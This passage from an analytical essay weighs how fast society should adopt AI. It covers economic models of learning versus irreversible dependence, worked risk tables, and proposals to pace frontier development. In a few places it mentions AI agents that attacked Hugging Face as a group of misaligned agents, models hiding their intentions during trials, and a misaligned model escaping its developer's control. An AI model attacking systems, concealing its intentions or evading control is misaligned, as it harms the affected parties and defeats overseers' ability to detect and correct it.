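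Some organisations depend on AI much more than the average. Technology companies make up two-thirds of the S&P 500 firms with deeply integrated AI. AI developers probably depend on it most, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. These developers would also have to find and stop a dangerous model, so their dependence matters more for existential risk than an ordinary firm's.

### Learning to rely on AI safely

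Because most use is still shallow, organisations can learn to rely on AI while it is easy to change course. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, meaning steps that reduce the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. They add that society has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses and measure whether they worked. Early use helps with all of this, provided the first failures are small enough to survive.

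Bernardi and colleagues give examples of safeguards for AI systems that make important decisions, but don't claim that any of them is enough. Regulators could keep AI out of some high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new drugs. Where AI does make such decisions, institutions could require human approval and audit the decisions before acting on them. If a system still causes harm, a government agency could remove it from its role, and shared incident reports could help others spot the same fault.

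The insurance company could take similar precautions from the start. It could send every tenth claim to a person and run the whole office without the agent for one day each quarter. That would keep some assessors in practice and show which other systems fail when the agent stops. Battu recommends comparable measures, including apprenticeships and regular tests of how people handle unfamiliar problems without help. These precautions would slow the company slightly in the first year, but if it waited until the third, it would no longer have the staff to carry them out.

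Adaptation can also come too late. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. They add that some problems could do permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that accept limits could fall behind those that refuse.

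Relying on AI early makes a later shutdown easier only if organisations keep the ability to work without it, and many won't unless someone makes them. A hospital will maintain its emergency procedures if inspectors test them, but an insurer that faces no such test has little reason to pay for human assessors it needs only when the system is down.

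## How fast to adopt when use both teaches and commits

Wider use of AI reveals dangers that small trials miss, but it also makes organisations more dependent on the systems that turn out to be dangerous. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change or abandon it cheaply, but they can't foresee most of the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much of the economy relies on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are cheap to correct if they prove wrong.

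Economists have recently tried to work out how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover the danger.

### If time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, so they continue to suffer the damage. In the paper's example, schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

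Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming:

*yearly change in belief = −λ × belief × (1 − belief)*

Here belief is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive. In their example, belief starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. They chose 20% because a survey of AI experts put existential risk at about 10%, and they wanted to include lesser harms.

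A sector should switch once the immediate gain outweighs the expected loss:

*gain from switching now > belief × λ × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if that happens*

They set the chance of being unable to switch back at one half, and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster occurs, their formulas give these paths for a technology that improves 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old one:

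| Years without a disaster | Belief in a disaster | Best adoption, slower technology | Best adoption, faster technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first two decades or so, society should adopt the faster-improving technology more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's power, so a sector that can't switch back loses more. Fast growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

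Companies left to themselves would adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, a company's own damage is the square root of the damage to society. With the slower technology, about 92% of sectors would have switched by year 30, compared with a best share of 29%. Companies can also adopt in the wrong order. It is best for society to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm, but companies start where they have least to lose. AI developers may be an example, since they are among the heaviest users.

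Actual adoption has been far faster than on these paths. Yu and colleagues find that the share of S&P 500 companies using AI in production or more deeply rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. On the best path for the slower technology, the same rise takes about seven years and starts only after two decades of waiting. The comparison is loose because Acemoglu and Lensman chose their numbers for illustration.

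The advice to wait depends on society learning at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads. The assumption seems reasonable for dangers that a laboratory can test for, such as a model giving useful help with making a pathogen, but it is a poor one for failures that appear once in 100,000 tasks. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that trying the technology in a few sectors might be worthwhile if people learn something from early use, but leave that question to later work.

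### If only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption. In the model that Gans (2024) presents in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, there are two periods, and the chance of discovering a danger in the first equals the share of the economy that adopts. If nobody adopts, nobody learns anything. If half the economy adopts and no harm appears, a 20% belief in danger falls to about 11%:

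*(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11*

In an invented example, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. Gans's model then gives the following best levels of adoption in the first period.

| Damage per period if dangerous | If use teaches nothing | If use teaches and people can reverse it | If use teaches but people can't reverse it |
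|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the expected damage is 1.1, slightly more than the benefit, so a society that could learn nothing should not adopt the technology. If society can learn and can reverse adoption, it should adopt across the whole economy immediately, because for a small expected loss in the first period it learns for certain whether to continue. If it can't reverse adoption, it should try the technology in 44% of the economy and keep it out of the rest until it knows more. In the top row, where adoption looks worthwhile from the start, irreversibility is a reason to keep the technology out of some of the economy.

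Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he compares to those of earlier information technology. People can survive such harms and respond to them. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds disruption to education and notes that such harms are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans's newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This is close to Collingridge's advice and more cautious than the full adoption that Gans's model sometimes supports.

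Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that use is what teaches, but they let the first users teach the most:

*chance of learning = (test users / users needed for certainty)^α*

The exponent α is below 1. If it is 0.5, a test with 1% of the users needed for certainty has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and a test with 25% of them has a 50% chance. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thinks the only way to address AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". Its model supports learning from users, but from far fewer than a normal product launch would reach.

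The best policy in their model has two stages. If the likely harm to society is small compared with the benefit, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it limits the product to a certain number of test users, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of a developer holding back a product to learn.

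Developers would also run tests voluntarily, but the tests would be too large, because developers ignore most of the harm to others and tend to be optimistic. A tax on harm doesn't solve this, since an optimistic developer expects to owe little. Adjusting the tax for each developer's optimism would give developers a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Limited liability weakens taxes further, because a company can't pay for damage greater than its wealth. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to collect the tax, so only a limit imposed beforehand could work.

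All this assumes that the regulator can withdraw the product after the test. If release is permanent, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should approve whatever looks beneficial at the start and forbid the rest. Gans still finds a partial trial worthwhile in that case, because the part of the economy that waited can act on what the trial shows. Guerreiro and colleagues miss this benefit because they represent a permanent release by giving the second period no weight.

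### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm learns more about the danger both as the scale grows and as time passes. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, since a side effect may appear only after many people have used the technology for several years.

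The regulator faces a firm that may know more than it does. It also doesn't know how much the firm cares about the harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can deal with both problems by setting an adaptive speed limit:

1. The regulator works out how it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.
2. It makes that path a ceiling, so the firm may go slower but not faster.
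3. It moves the ceiling as new evidence arrives from use or from the passage of time.

This policy gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows and however selfish it is. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than the regulator's own best path. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the ceiling. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society, because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. So when the firm wants to slow down, society benefits from the delay too.

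They also prove that, if the technology can be scaled only to a finite number of levels, every other policy with the same guarantee gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This matters for AI because governments and companies have often revised their safety promises.

The guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the firm, but the regulator still needs its own estimate of how likely and how bad the technology's danger is. If that estimate is too optimistic, it will set the ceiling too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the ceiling and how to enforce it. They also use a single number for a technology's scale, covering both development and deployment, so a government can't use their result to decide whether to allow wide use of existing models while holding back stronger ones.

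They think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which have caused no significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack caused only limited damage, so it doesn't refute them, but it shows why they want the limit to change with the evidence.

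### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. There is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe once everyone uses it. Society first adopts it in part of the economy. If it detects the danger, it tries to reverse the adoption, and if it detects nothing, it goes on to full adoption. The risk that remains is:

*remaining risk = 20% × (1 − chance of detection × chance that reversal succeeds)*

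| Trial adoption | Chance of detection | Chance that reversal succeeds | Risk from undetected danger | Risk from danger detected too late to reverse | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | – | – | 20% | – | 20% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.75 | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2% | 10.8% | 12.8% |

Almost all the remaining risk in a small trial comes from danger that nobody noticed, while in a large trial people nearly always notice the danger but usually can't stop. The 30% trial is the best of the three because it balances these two failures. Never adopting the technology would remove the risk but also give up the benefits, which the example leaves out.

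The best level of adoption depends on how quickly reversal becomes harder as adoption grows. The next table keeps the chances of detection the same and changes only the chances of reversal.

| How quickly reversal gets harder | Chance of reversal at 10%, 30% and 50% | Remaining risk at 10%, 30% and 50% | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 | 11%, 6.4%, 5.6% | 50% |
| As in the main example | 0.9, 0.75, 0.4 | 11%, 8%, 12.8% | 30% |
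| Quickly | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 11%, 12%, 16.4% | 10% |

Society can influence which row of the table applies to it. If companies keep staff who can do the work and practise running without AI, reversal stays easier and a larger trial becomes safe. In the main example, keeping the chance of reversal at 0.8 instead of 0.4 in a 50% trial would cut the remaining risk from 12.8% to 5.6%. Perfect detection in the same trial, with reversal still at 0.4, would cut it only to 12%. A society that already uses a technology widely may therefore gain more from practising without it than from better monitoring.

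Growing in steps works better than any single trial. Suppose society starts at 10%, waits, and moves to 30% and then 50% only if it has detected nothing. It catches half of all dangers at the first step, when reversal is easiest, and another 30% and 10% at the next two:

*20% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.4) = 5.7%*

This is the advantage of an adaptive speed limit over a one-off decision. The steps help only if society waits long enough at each level for the danger to show, which competition makes difficult. If it went from 10% to 50% before anyone had studied the first failures, it would discover most of the dangers at 50% and end up with nearly the large trial's 12.8%.

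### Whether the models fit existential risk

The economists assume that people survive the bad news and can respond to it. With an existential risk, the first clear signal may be the catastrophe itself. If only half the signals in the example were survivable warnings, the remaining risk would be 15.5%, 14% and 16.4% for the three trials. The 30% trial would still be best, but its advantage over no trial would fall by half. If no warning were survivable, people would learn nothing from trials in time to respond, and a larger trial might only bring the catastrophe sooner.

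If a model hides its intentions, adding ordinary users to the trial may not make detection more likely. If the chance of detection stayed at 0.5 at every trial size, the remaining risk would be 11%, 12.5% and 16% from the smallest trial to the largest, so the smallest would be best.

In these models the damage also grows with adoption, so a technology that a tenth of the economy uses does roughly a tenth of the harm it would do if the whole economy used it. This assumption fits a gradual loss of human influence but not a sudden loss of control, because a misaligned model could escape its developer's control before it had any customers.

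Evidence from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Acemoglu and Lensman treat whether the technology is dangerous as a single fact, fixed from the start. After the 30% trial in the example, a society that detected nothing would lower its estimate of the danger from 20% to about 5%. But if the next model's danger would have different causes, the estimate for that model starts again near 20%.

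The new model also arrives in an economy that already relies on the old one. If customers can switch by changing a setting, adoption may begin near 100%, where reversal is hardest. Suppose that at that level people detect a danger 95% of the time but can reverse adoption only 10% of the time. The remaining risk is then about 18%, hardly lower than with no trial. Having adopted the technology slowly years earlier doesn't prevent this, but society can avoid it by introducing each stronger model to a few users first and keeping the old one running for everyone else.

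Losing everything also counts as a fairly small loss in the models. With the numbers Acemoglu and Lensman use, permanently losing all the output of the old technology is equivalent to losing 50 years of output at its present level, because they discount the future at 4% a year while that output grows at 2%. They acknowledge in a footnote that this simple way of weighing damage against consumption may not hold for existential risk. Someone who cares about future generations would count the loss as much larger and accept a longer delay to avoid it.

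### If adoption pays for the next technology

None of these models allows sales of one technology to fund a more dangerous successor. Acemoglu and Lensman fix the rate at which the new technology improves, regardless of adoption, and the other models have no successor. They therefore leave out the funding effect, which could make a larger trial worse even if people learned a lot from it.

The worked example can include it by adding a fixed amount of risk for every ten percentage points of adoption during the trial:

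| Trial adoption | No funding effect | 0.5 points per ten points of adoption | 2 points per ten points of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial (100% at once) | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 11% | 11.5% | 13% |
| 30% | 8% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 12.8% | 15.3% | 22.8% |

The funding effect raises the risk most for the largest trials, so it favours smaller ones. The 10% trial becomes the best of the three once this effect adds more than 1.5 points of risk for each ten points of adoption. At the earlier hypothetical rate of 0.4 points of risk for every two months, the sales from each ten points of adoption would have to bring dangerous models forward by seven and a half months. That is more than the roughly six months estimated earlier for strong sales across the whole industry. If each month added five times as much risk, six weeks would be enough.

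The funding effect also reduces what people learn. If sales speed up the next model, it may arrive before anyone has studied the current one's failures. If only half of the lessons then applied to the model that mattered, the 30% trial would lose half its advantage over the 10% trial. A funding effect of 0.75 points per ten points of adoption would then be enough to reverse their ranking.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, raising the technology's growth advantage from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points cuts the best level of adoption after 40 years from 78% to 30%. They compare two technologies, rather than one whose growth depends on sales. But if adoption itself caused the faster growth, a regulator would have a further reason to slow adoption. That reason disappears if money from a trial doesn't fund frontier development, because then only the existing technology's risk matters.

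## Whether use can grow while frontier development slows

There are two ways to try to keep the benefits of applied AI without funding more dangerous models. People who build applications can choose projects that reduce risk more than the resulting payments to AI developers increase it. Governments and companies can restrict how developers use the money, so that sales no longer lead to stronger models.

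### Choosing what to speed up

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that people who worry about existential risk should speed up the development of particular AI tools instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Some of these tools would improve judgement, for example by forecasting the effects of new technology or checking facts. Others would help rivals coordinate, by finding terms both sides prefer or checking that both comply with a treaty. The rest would address specific dangers, for example by automating alignment research, protecting models from theft or detecting a new pandemic early.

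The argument depends on the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI will be able to help design a pandemic virus in month 20, and a system that detects such viruses will be ready in month 22. The world would face the danger without the detector for two months. A team that finished the detector three months earlier would close this gap while hardly changing the pace of AI.

A team can speed up an application more when the market isn't already serving the need well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think extra work might speed up fashionable or obviously profitable applications by only a few weeks or months, but could speed up those that are hard to imagine or earn little money by many months or even years. This fits Christiano's view that work in neglected fields gains the most time.

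A small team can do much of the work of speeding up a beneficial application on its own. It can collect training examples, write a test to measure progress, build software around an existing model, or prepare a health agency to use the result. Delaying a harmful application more often requires competitors to agree.

However, these tools still run on somebody's model, and users of the strongest models mostly pay companies that are building stronger ones. For a small tool this hardly matters. Suppose it pays $10 million a year to a developer with revenue of $40 billion, which is 0.025% of the total. If half of that percentage becomes extra compute, as in the earlier estimate, and compute grows fivefold a year, stronger models arrive about 40 minutes sooner:

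*0.000125 / ln(5) ≈ 0.00008 years ≈ 41 minutes*

Even a tool that paid the developer $1 billion a year would bring stronger models forward by only about three days. Closing a two-month gap in the world's defences would easily outweigh that.

A more serious objection is that some tools speed up AI research directly. An agent that runs experiments on alignment can also run experiments on making models stronger, and its developer has a commercial reason to use it for both. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want safety research automated early enough to keep up with capabilities research. That may be hard, since both kinds of research consist largely of writing code and running experiments. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also acknowledge that training a model to do well on one task can improve it at others, and they recommend measures that cause little of this spillover.

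Coordination tools could also do harm. A tool that makes promises binding could make threats credible too, which would help extortionists. A small group might use such tools to gain power and keep it, or humanity might commit itself to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on this area. They support this with plausible mechanisms but give no case in which a tool measurably reduced the risk.

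### Five kinds of work compared

Applications also differ in who gets the money, who sees the failures and who can switch the model off. The table rates five kinds of work, assuming projects of similar size. The ratings are rough judgements. A closed model is one that customers can use only through its developer or a company the developer has authorised.

| Kind of work | Money for stronger models | What people learn about dangers | Effect on control |
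|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up on a closed model | Medium | A lot, if the field is new | The supplier can withdraw the model, but customers come to rely on it |
| A laboratory's own agent product | High | A lot, because the laboratory has the records | The laboratory can withdraw it, but would lose its own income |
| An open-weight model run in-house | Low | Little that outsiders see | Nobody can recall the model |
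| A tool that reduces a particular risk | Low while the tool is small | Depends on the tool | Can improve control, unless people trust it too much |
| A public test of what models can do | Very low | A lot about ability, little about everyday use | None directly |

An AI product speeds up frontier development most when a frontier laboratory sells it directly. Suppose a customer spends $100 on programming help. A start-up might pass $60 to the laboratory whose model it uses, but a laboratory that sells its own agent receives all $100. The laboratory can also use what it learns from training the agent to build its next model, and its researchers can use the agent themselves. But the laboratory can also trace a failure to its cause and correct the model, which a start-up usually can't.

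When a firm runs an open-weight model in-house, it may be the only one to find out when its agent misbehaves. Open-weight models are therefore a better choice for work where a failure would do little damage, such as sorting invoices, than for work where someone outside the firm might need to step in.

A public test can speed up AI by attracting investors or giving developers a target, even though it has no customers and so creates neither sales nor dependence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend tests for useful tools because developers improve what they can measure. A test of hacking ability would help developers improve that too, so evaluators have reason to keep its tasks private.

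A start-up can also improve its net effect on existential risk without changing its product. It can enter a neglected field, use a cheaper open-weight model for routine work and publish the failures its customers report. But none of this stops the industry's other revenue from funding stronger models.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Pacing proposals would limit how developers use that revenue. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. The signers wanted the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown.

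In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an immediate slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how far a group of misaligned agents would go. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

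He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, provided they can verify them.

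Anthropic committed itself to the first step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean continuing to train models while giving companies time to align and safeguard each one and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from today's models, so he expects that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano similarly judged later days to be more valuable than earlier ones.

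In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that helps build its own successors. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for this kind of research, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a wait need not keep the model from customers, who could use it while research on its successor went more slowly.

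Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never says whether he would want a pause that covered every relevant developer. Amodei also acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but speeds the field up. Some politicians want more than pacing. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

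The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants companies to have incentives to move computing power and staff away from automated AI research if it crosses a defined risk threshold. Companies could use those resources to serve customers and develop new applications, or to make AI research safer.

The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". It offers four options:

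| Option | Rule | What customers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | More service from existing models | Companies can prepare data for later training |
| Compute floors | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Better models, but later | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is worth less |
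| Older research assistants | Only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | New models before the company's own AI researchers can use them | Auditors must recognise AI research |
| Risk cap | For example, under 1% existential risk per company per month | Whatever the assessors consider safe enough | It depends on accurate and honest assessments |

The project's members see the pause as a stopgap until one of the other rules is ready. They are confident that aggressive pacing would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030.

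Companies could get around the compute rules, for example by selling an outside firm access to their models, having that firm generate training data, and buying the data back. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations, and would let auditors inspect the companies from the inside. Companies would also have to publish their safety research, because auditors can't easily tell it from capabilities research. A company that secretly used its safety share to build stronger models would then pay for all the work but have to share the results with its competitors.

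The floors would slow frontier development a great deal, but they would not remove the funding effect. Anthropic now uses about two-thirds of its computing power for research and internal work, and the floors would leave 5% for research on capabilities. However, a floor fixes a share, so the amount still grows with the total. If the total grew fourfold a year, the 5% would match today's amount after about 22 months:

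*ln(66% / 5%) / ln(4) ≈ 1.9 years*

Sales would help pay for that growth, except while a full pause or a fixed limit on research compute was in place.

The rule about older research assistants would put new models into public use before companies could use them to build successors. Elon Musk suggested nearly the opposite: according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but it would also remove the warnings that come from wide use and increase the overhang.

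The 1% risk cap is high. Three companies that each ran this risk for 17 months would together have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. The project points out that American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project chose such a loose limit because it thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve.

### Danger from keeping a model and from building the next

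The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished state hazard, which builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, from step hazard, which comes with each move to a new situation. For example, a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus runs a small risk of a leak every month, and a separate risk each time it creates a more dangerous strain.

An AI model in use has some chance each month of escaping control or helping a terrorist. Training a stronger model adds another risk, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. A pause in training removes this second risk while it lasts, but the first continues if customers keep using the existing model.

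Suppose the present model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk a month and building the next one adds 10 points. If the next model arrives in 6 months, the total is 11.2 points. If a slowdown delays it to month 18, the total is 13.6. The slowdown therefore increases risk unless safety work during the extra year removes at least 2.4 points, by cutting the risk of building the next model from 10 points to 7.6 or by making the existing model safer.

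A pause that moves more computing power to customers could also raise the state hazard, because companies would run more agents, give them more permissions and rely on them more. Switching off the existing model would remove this hazard but also end the benefits of using the model.

### What a developer does with a pause

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how a frontier developer could divide its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts at the point where AI fully automates software engineering. At full speed, the developer then takes 18 months to build AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The monthly danger of losing control of AI irreversibly is:

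*hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)*

Safety knowledge accumulates and protects every later model. At full speed, the developer gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to research on stronger models and 5% to safety. Total computing power doubles every six months, and the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75%.

Now suppose the developer stops improving its model for the first 12 months and then advances at the usual pace. The total hazard becomes:

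*hazard after the pause = hazard ahead × e^(−12 × monthly learning) + hazard during the pause*

The result depends heavily on what happens to the computing power that research no longer uses:

| Use of computing power during the pause | Customers | Safety research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| Everything serves customers | 100% | 0% | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 95% | 5% | 40% |
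| Safety research takes over the other research share | 45% | 55% | 15% |

The 57% comes from putting Gan's numbers into the formula. Keeping just 5% of computing power for safety makes a large difference because Gan assumes that the first few percent yield the most learning. Gan also assumes that half of a developer's usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, since some of it comes from studying models in use. As a result, even a pause in which all computing power serves customers lowers the risk.

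Customers can also gain in the last case. Their share stays at 45%, but total computing power quadruples over the year, so they end the year with four times as much as they started with. In the model, use and safety research can both grow while the frontier stands still, if computing power keeps growing.

Gan then considers two stricter promises. The danger must stay below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no advance may come more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. To keep the first promise, safety research would have to halve the final model's danger almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in all. Development may last at most 30 months, so no plan can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 / 30).

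One plan that can keep them works as follows:

1. For 12 months, the developer devotes all its computing power to safety. The model does not improve, and customers get nothing.
2. The developer then follows its original path of progress, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, it needs only a quarter of its original research share: *50% / 4 = 12.5%*.
3. The other 87.5% continues to go to safety research. Customers get service again in month 30, once the final model is ready.

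This plan fulfills both promises only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value of the service for the first two and a half years, but only 13% of its value over five years, because service from the later, stronger models is worth much more.

No current company could survive this plan without help. Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and under the plan it would have almost no revenue for 30 months. The model does not account for money.

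Customers can lose less if a regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. In that case, the developer devotes 7.5 months to safety alone, then gives 21% of its computing power to research on stronger models, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This plan also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of five-year value, though they still lose about half of the first two years' value. Better evidence about whether safety research works would therefore help customers as well as regulators.

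All these percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured the quantities behind them. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the year of delay and the 40% risk that a good system of risk caps might achieve. It gave its figures for speed and risk as an example and said it was highly uncertain. Gan interpreted the 40% as the result of a one-year pause and worked backwards to conclude that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, so the 40% in the table is an input to the model. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the overall danger, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

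If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger. In that case, compute floors raise the risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. A rule that only older models may assist research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Even with productive safety research, a pause that serves only customers reduces risk only if it starts before about month 15.

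The plans also depend on early lessons carrying over to later models. If half of the knowledge is lost by the end, the plan with 12 months of safety work needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. State hazard in Gan's model depends on how capable AI is, but not on how many people use it. This omission matters little at first, since a year with the initial AI model adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk even if nobody learns anything. With stronger models, rapid growth in use could cancel much of the benefit of a pause.

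### Whether the separation would last

When a pause ends, developers can use the computing power they accumulated during it for research. By Gan's formulas, a developer that pauses for the first 12 months and then returns half of its computing power to research reaches the final model in month 23, only 5 months late, because it has much more computing power by then. The AI Futures Project describes such unused capacity as "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress once an international agreement collapsed.

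Without a rule for the period after the pause, customers' payments during the pause would still buy stronger models, only later. Gan's plans prevent this by giving research a smaller share, which keeps the developer to its old pace. The pause then delays the frontier by the full 12 months.

Gan finds that a pause at the start, followed by catching up quickly, can lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the developer later spends less time with each dangerous model. This result assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If hurried steps are more dangerous, a pause followed by a rush could increase the risk.

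Computing power might also grow more slowly during a pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months whatever the developer does, but investors are paying for much of it in the hope of stronger models. If they funded fewer chips, developers would have less computing power for catching up, and also less for serving customers and doing safety research.

Rivals limit how long a pause can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies paused, because much of its progress comes from copying them. A pause by the United States alone could therefore last at most about a year before China caught up. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, University of Southern California researcher Mayank Kejriwal warns that slowing a few leading firms "will not stop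 progress globally".

If only some American companies slow down, their customers can switch to one that doesn't. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought in September that other companies would struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, a slowdown by those two would slow most frontier development. Google's progress since then casts doubt on that prediction. According to Freedom Bunker, Google claims that the last of its autumn models took first place in a ranking of coding agents.

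AI adoption can continue even if frontier development slows. Maya Mikhailov, head of the software company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that businesses wouldn't stop adopting AI for lack of newer models, since most don't use the most advanced ones. The National argues that companies first need to connect models to their own data, redesign work and train staff. It compares this with electricity, which factories had long before they reorganised production around it. It also cites an experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. However, the tools dated from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since.

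PYMNTS reports that the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI developers' business revenue. If these businesses want the strongest models, slower frontier development could cut sales sharply even if the other 99% kept buying as before. But in an industry-wide pause, they would have no better model to switch to, so developers might keep most of this revenue for a while.

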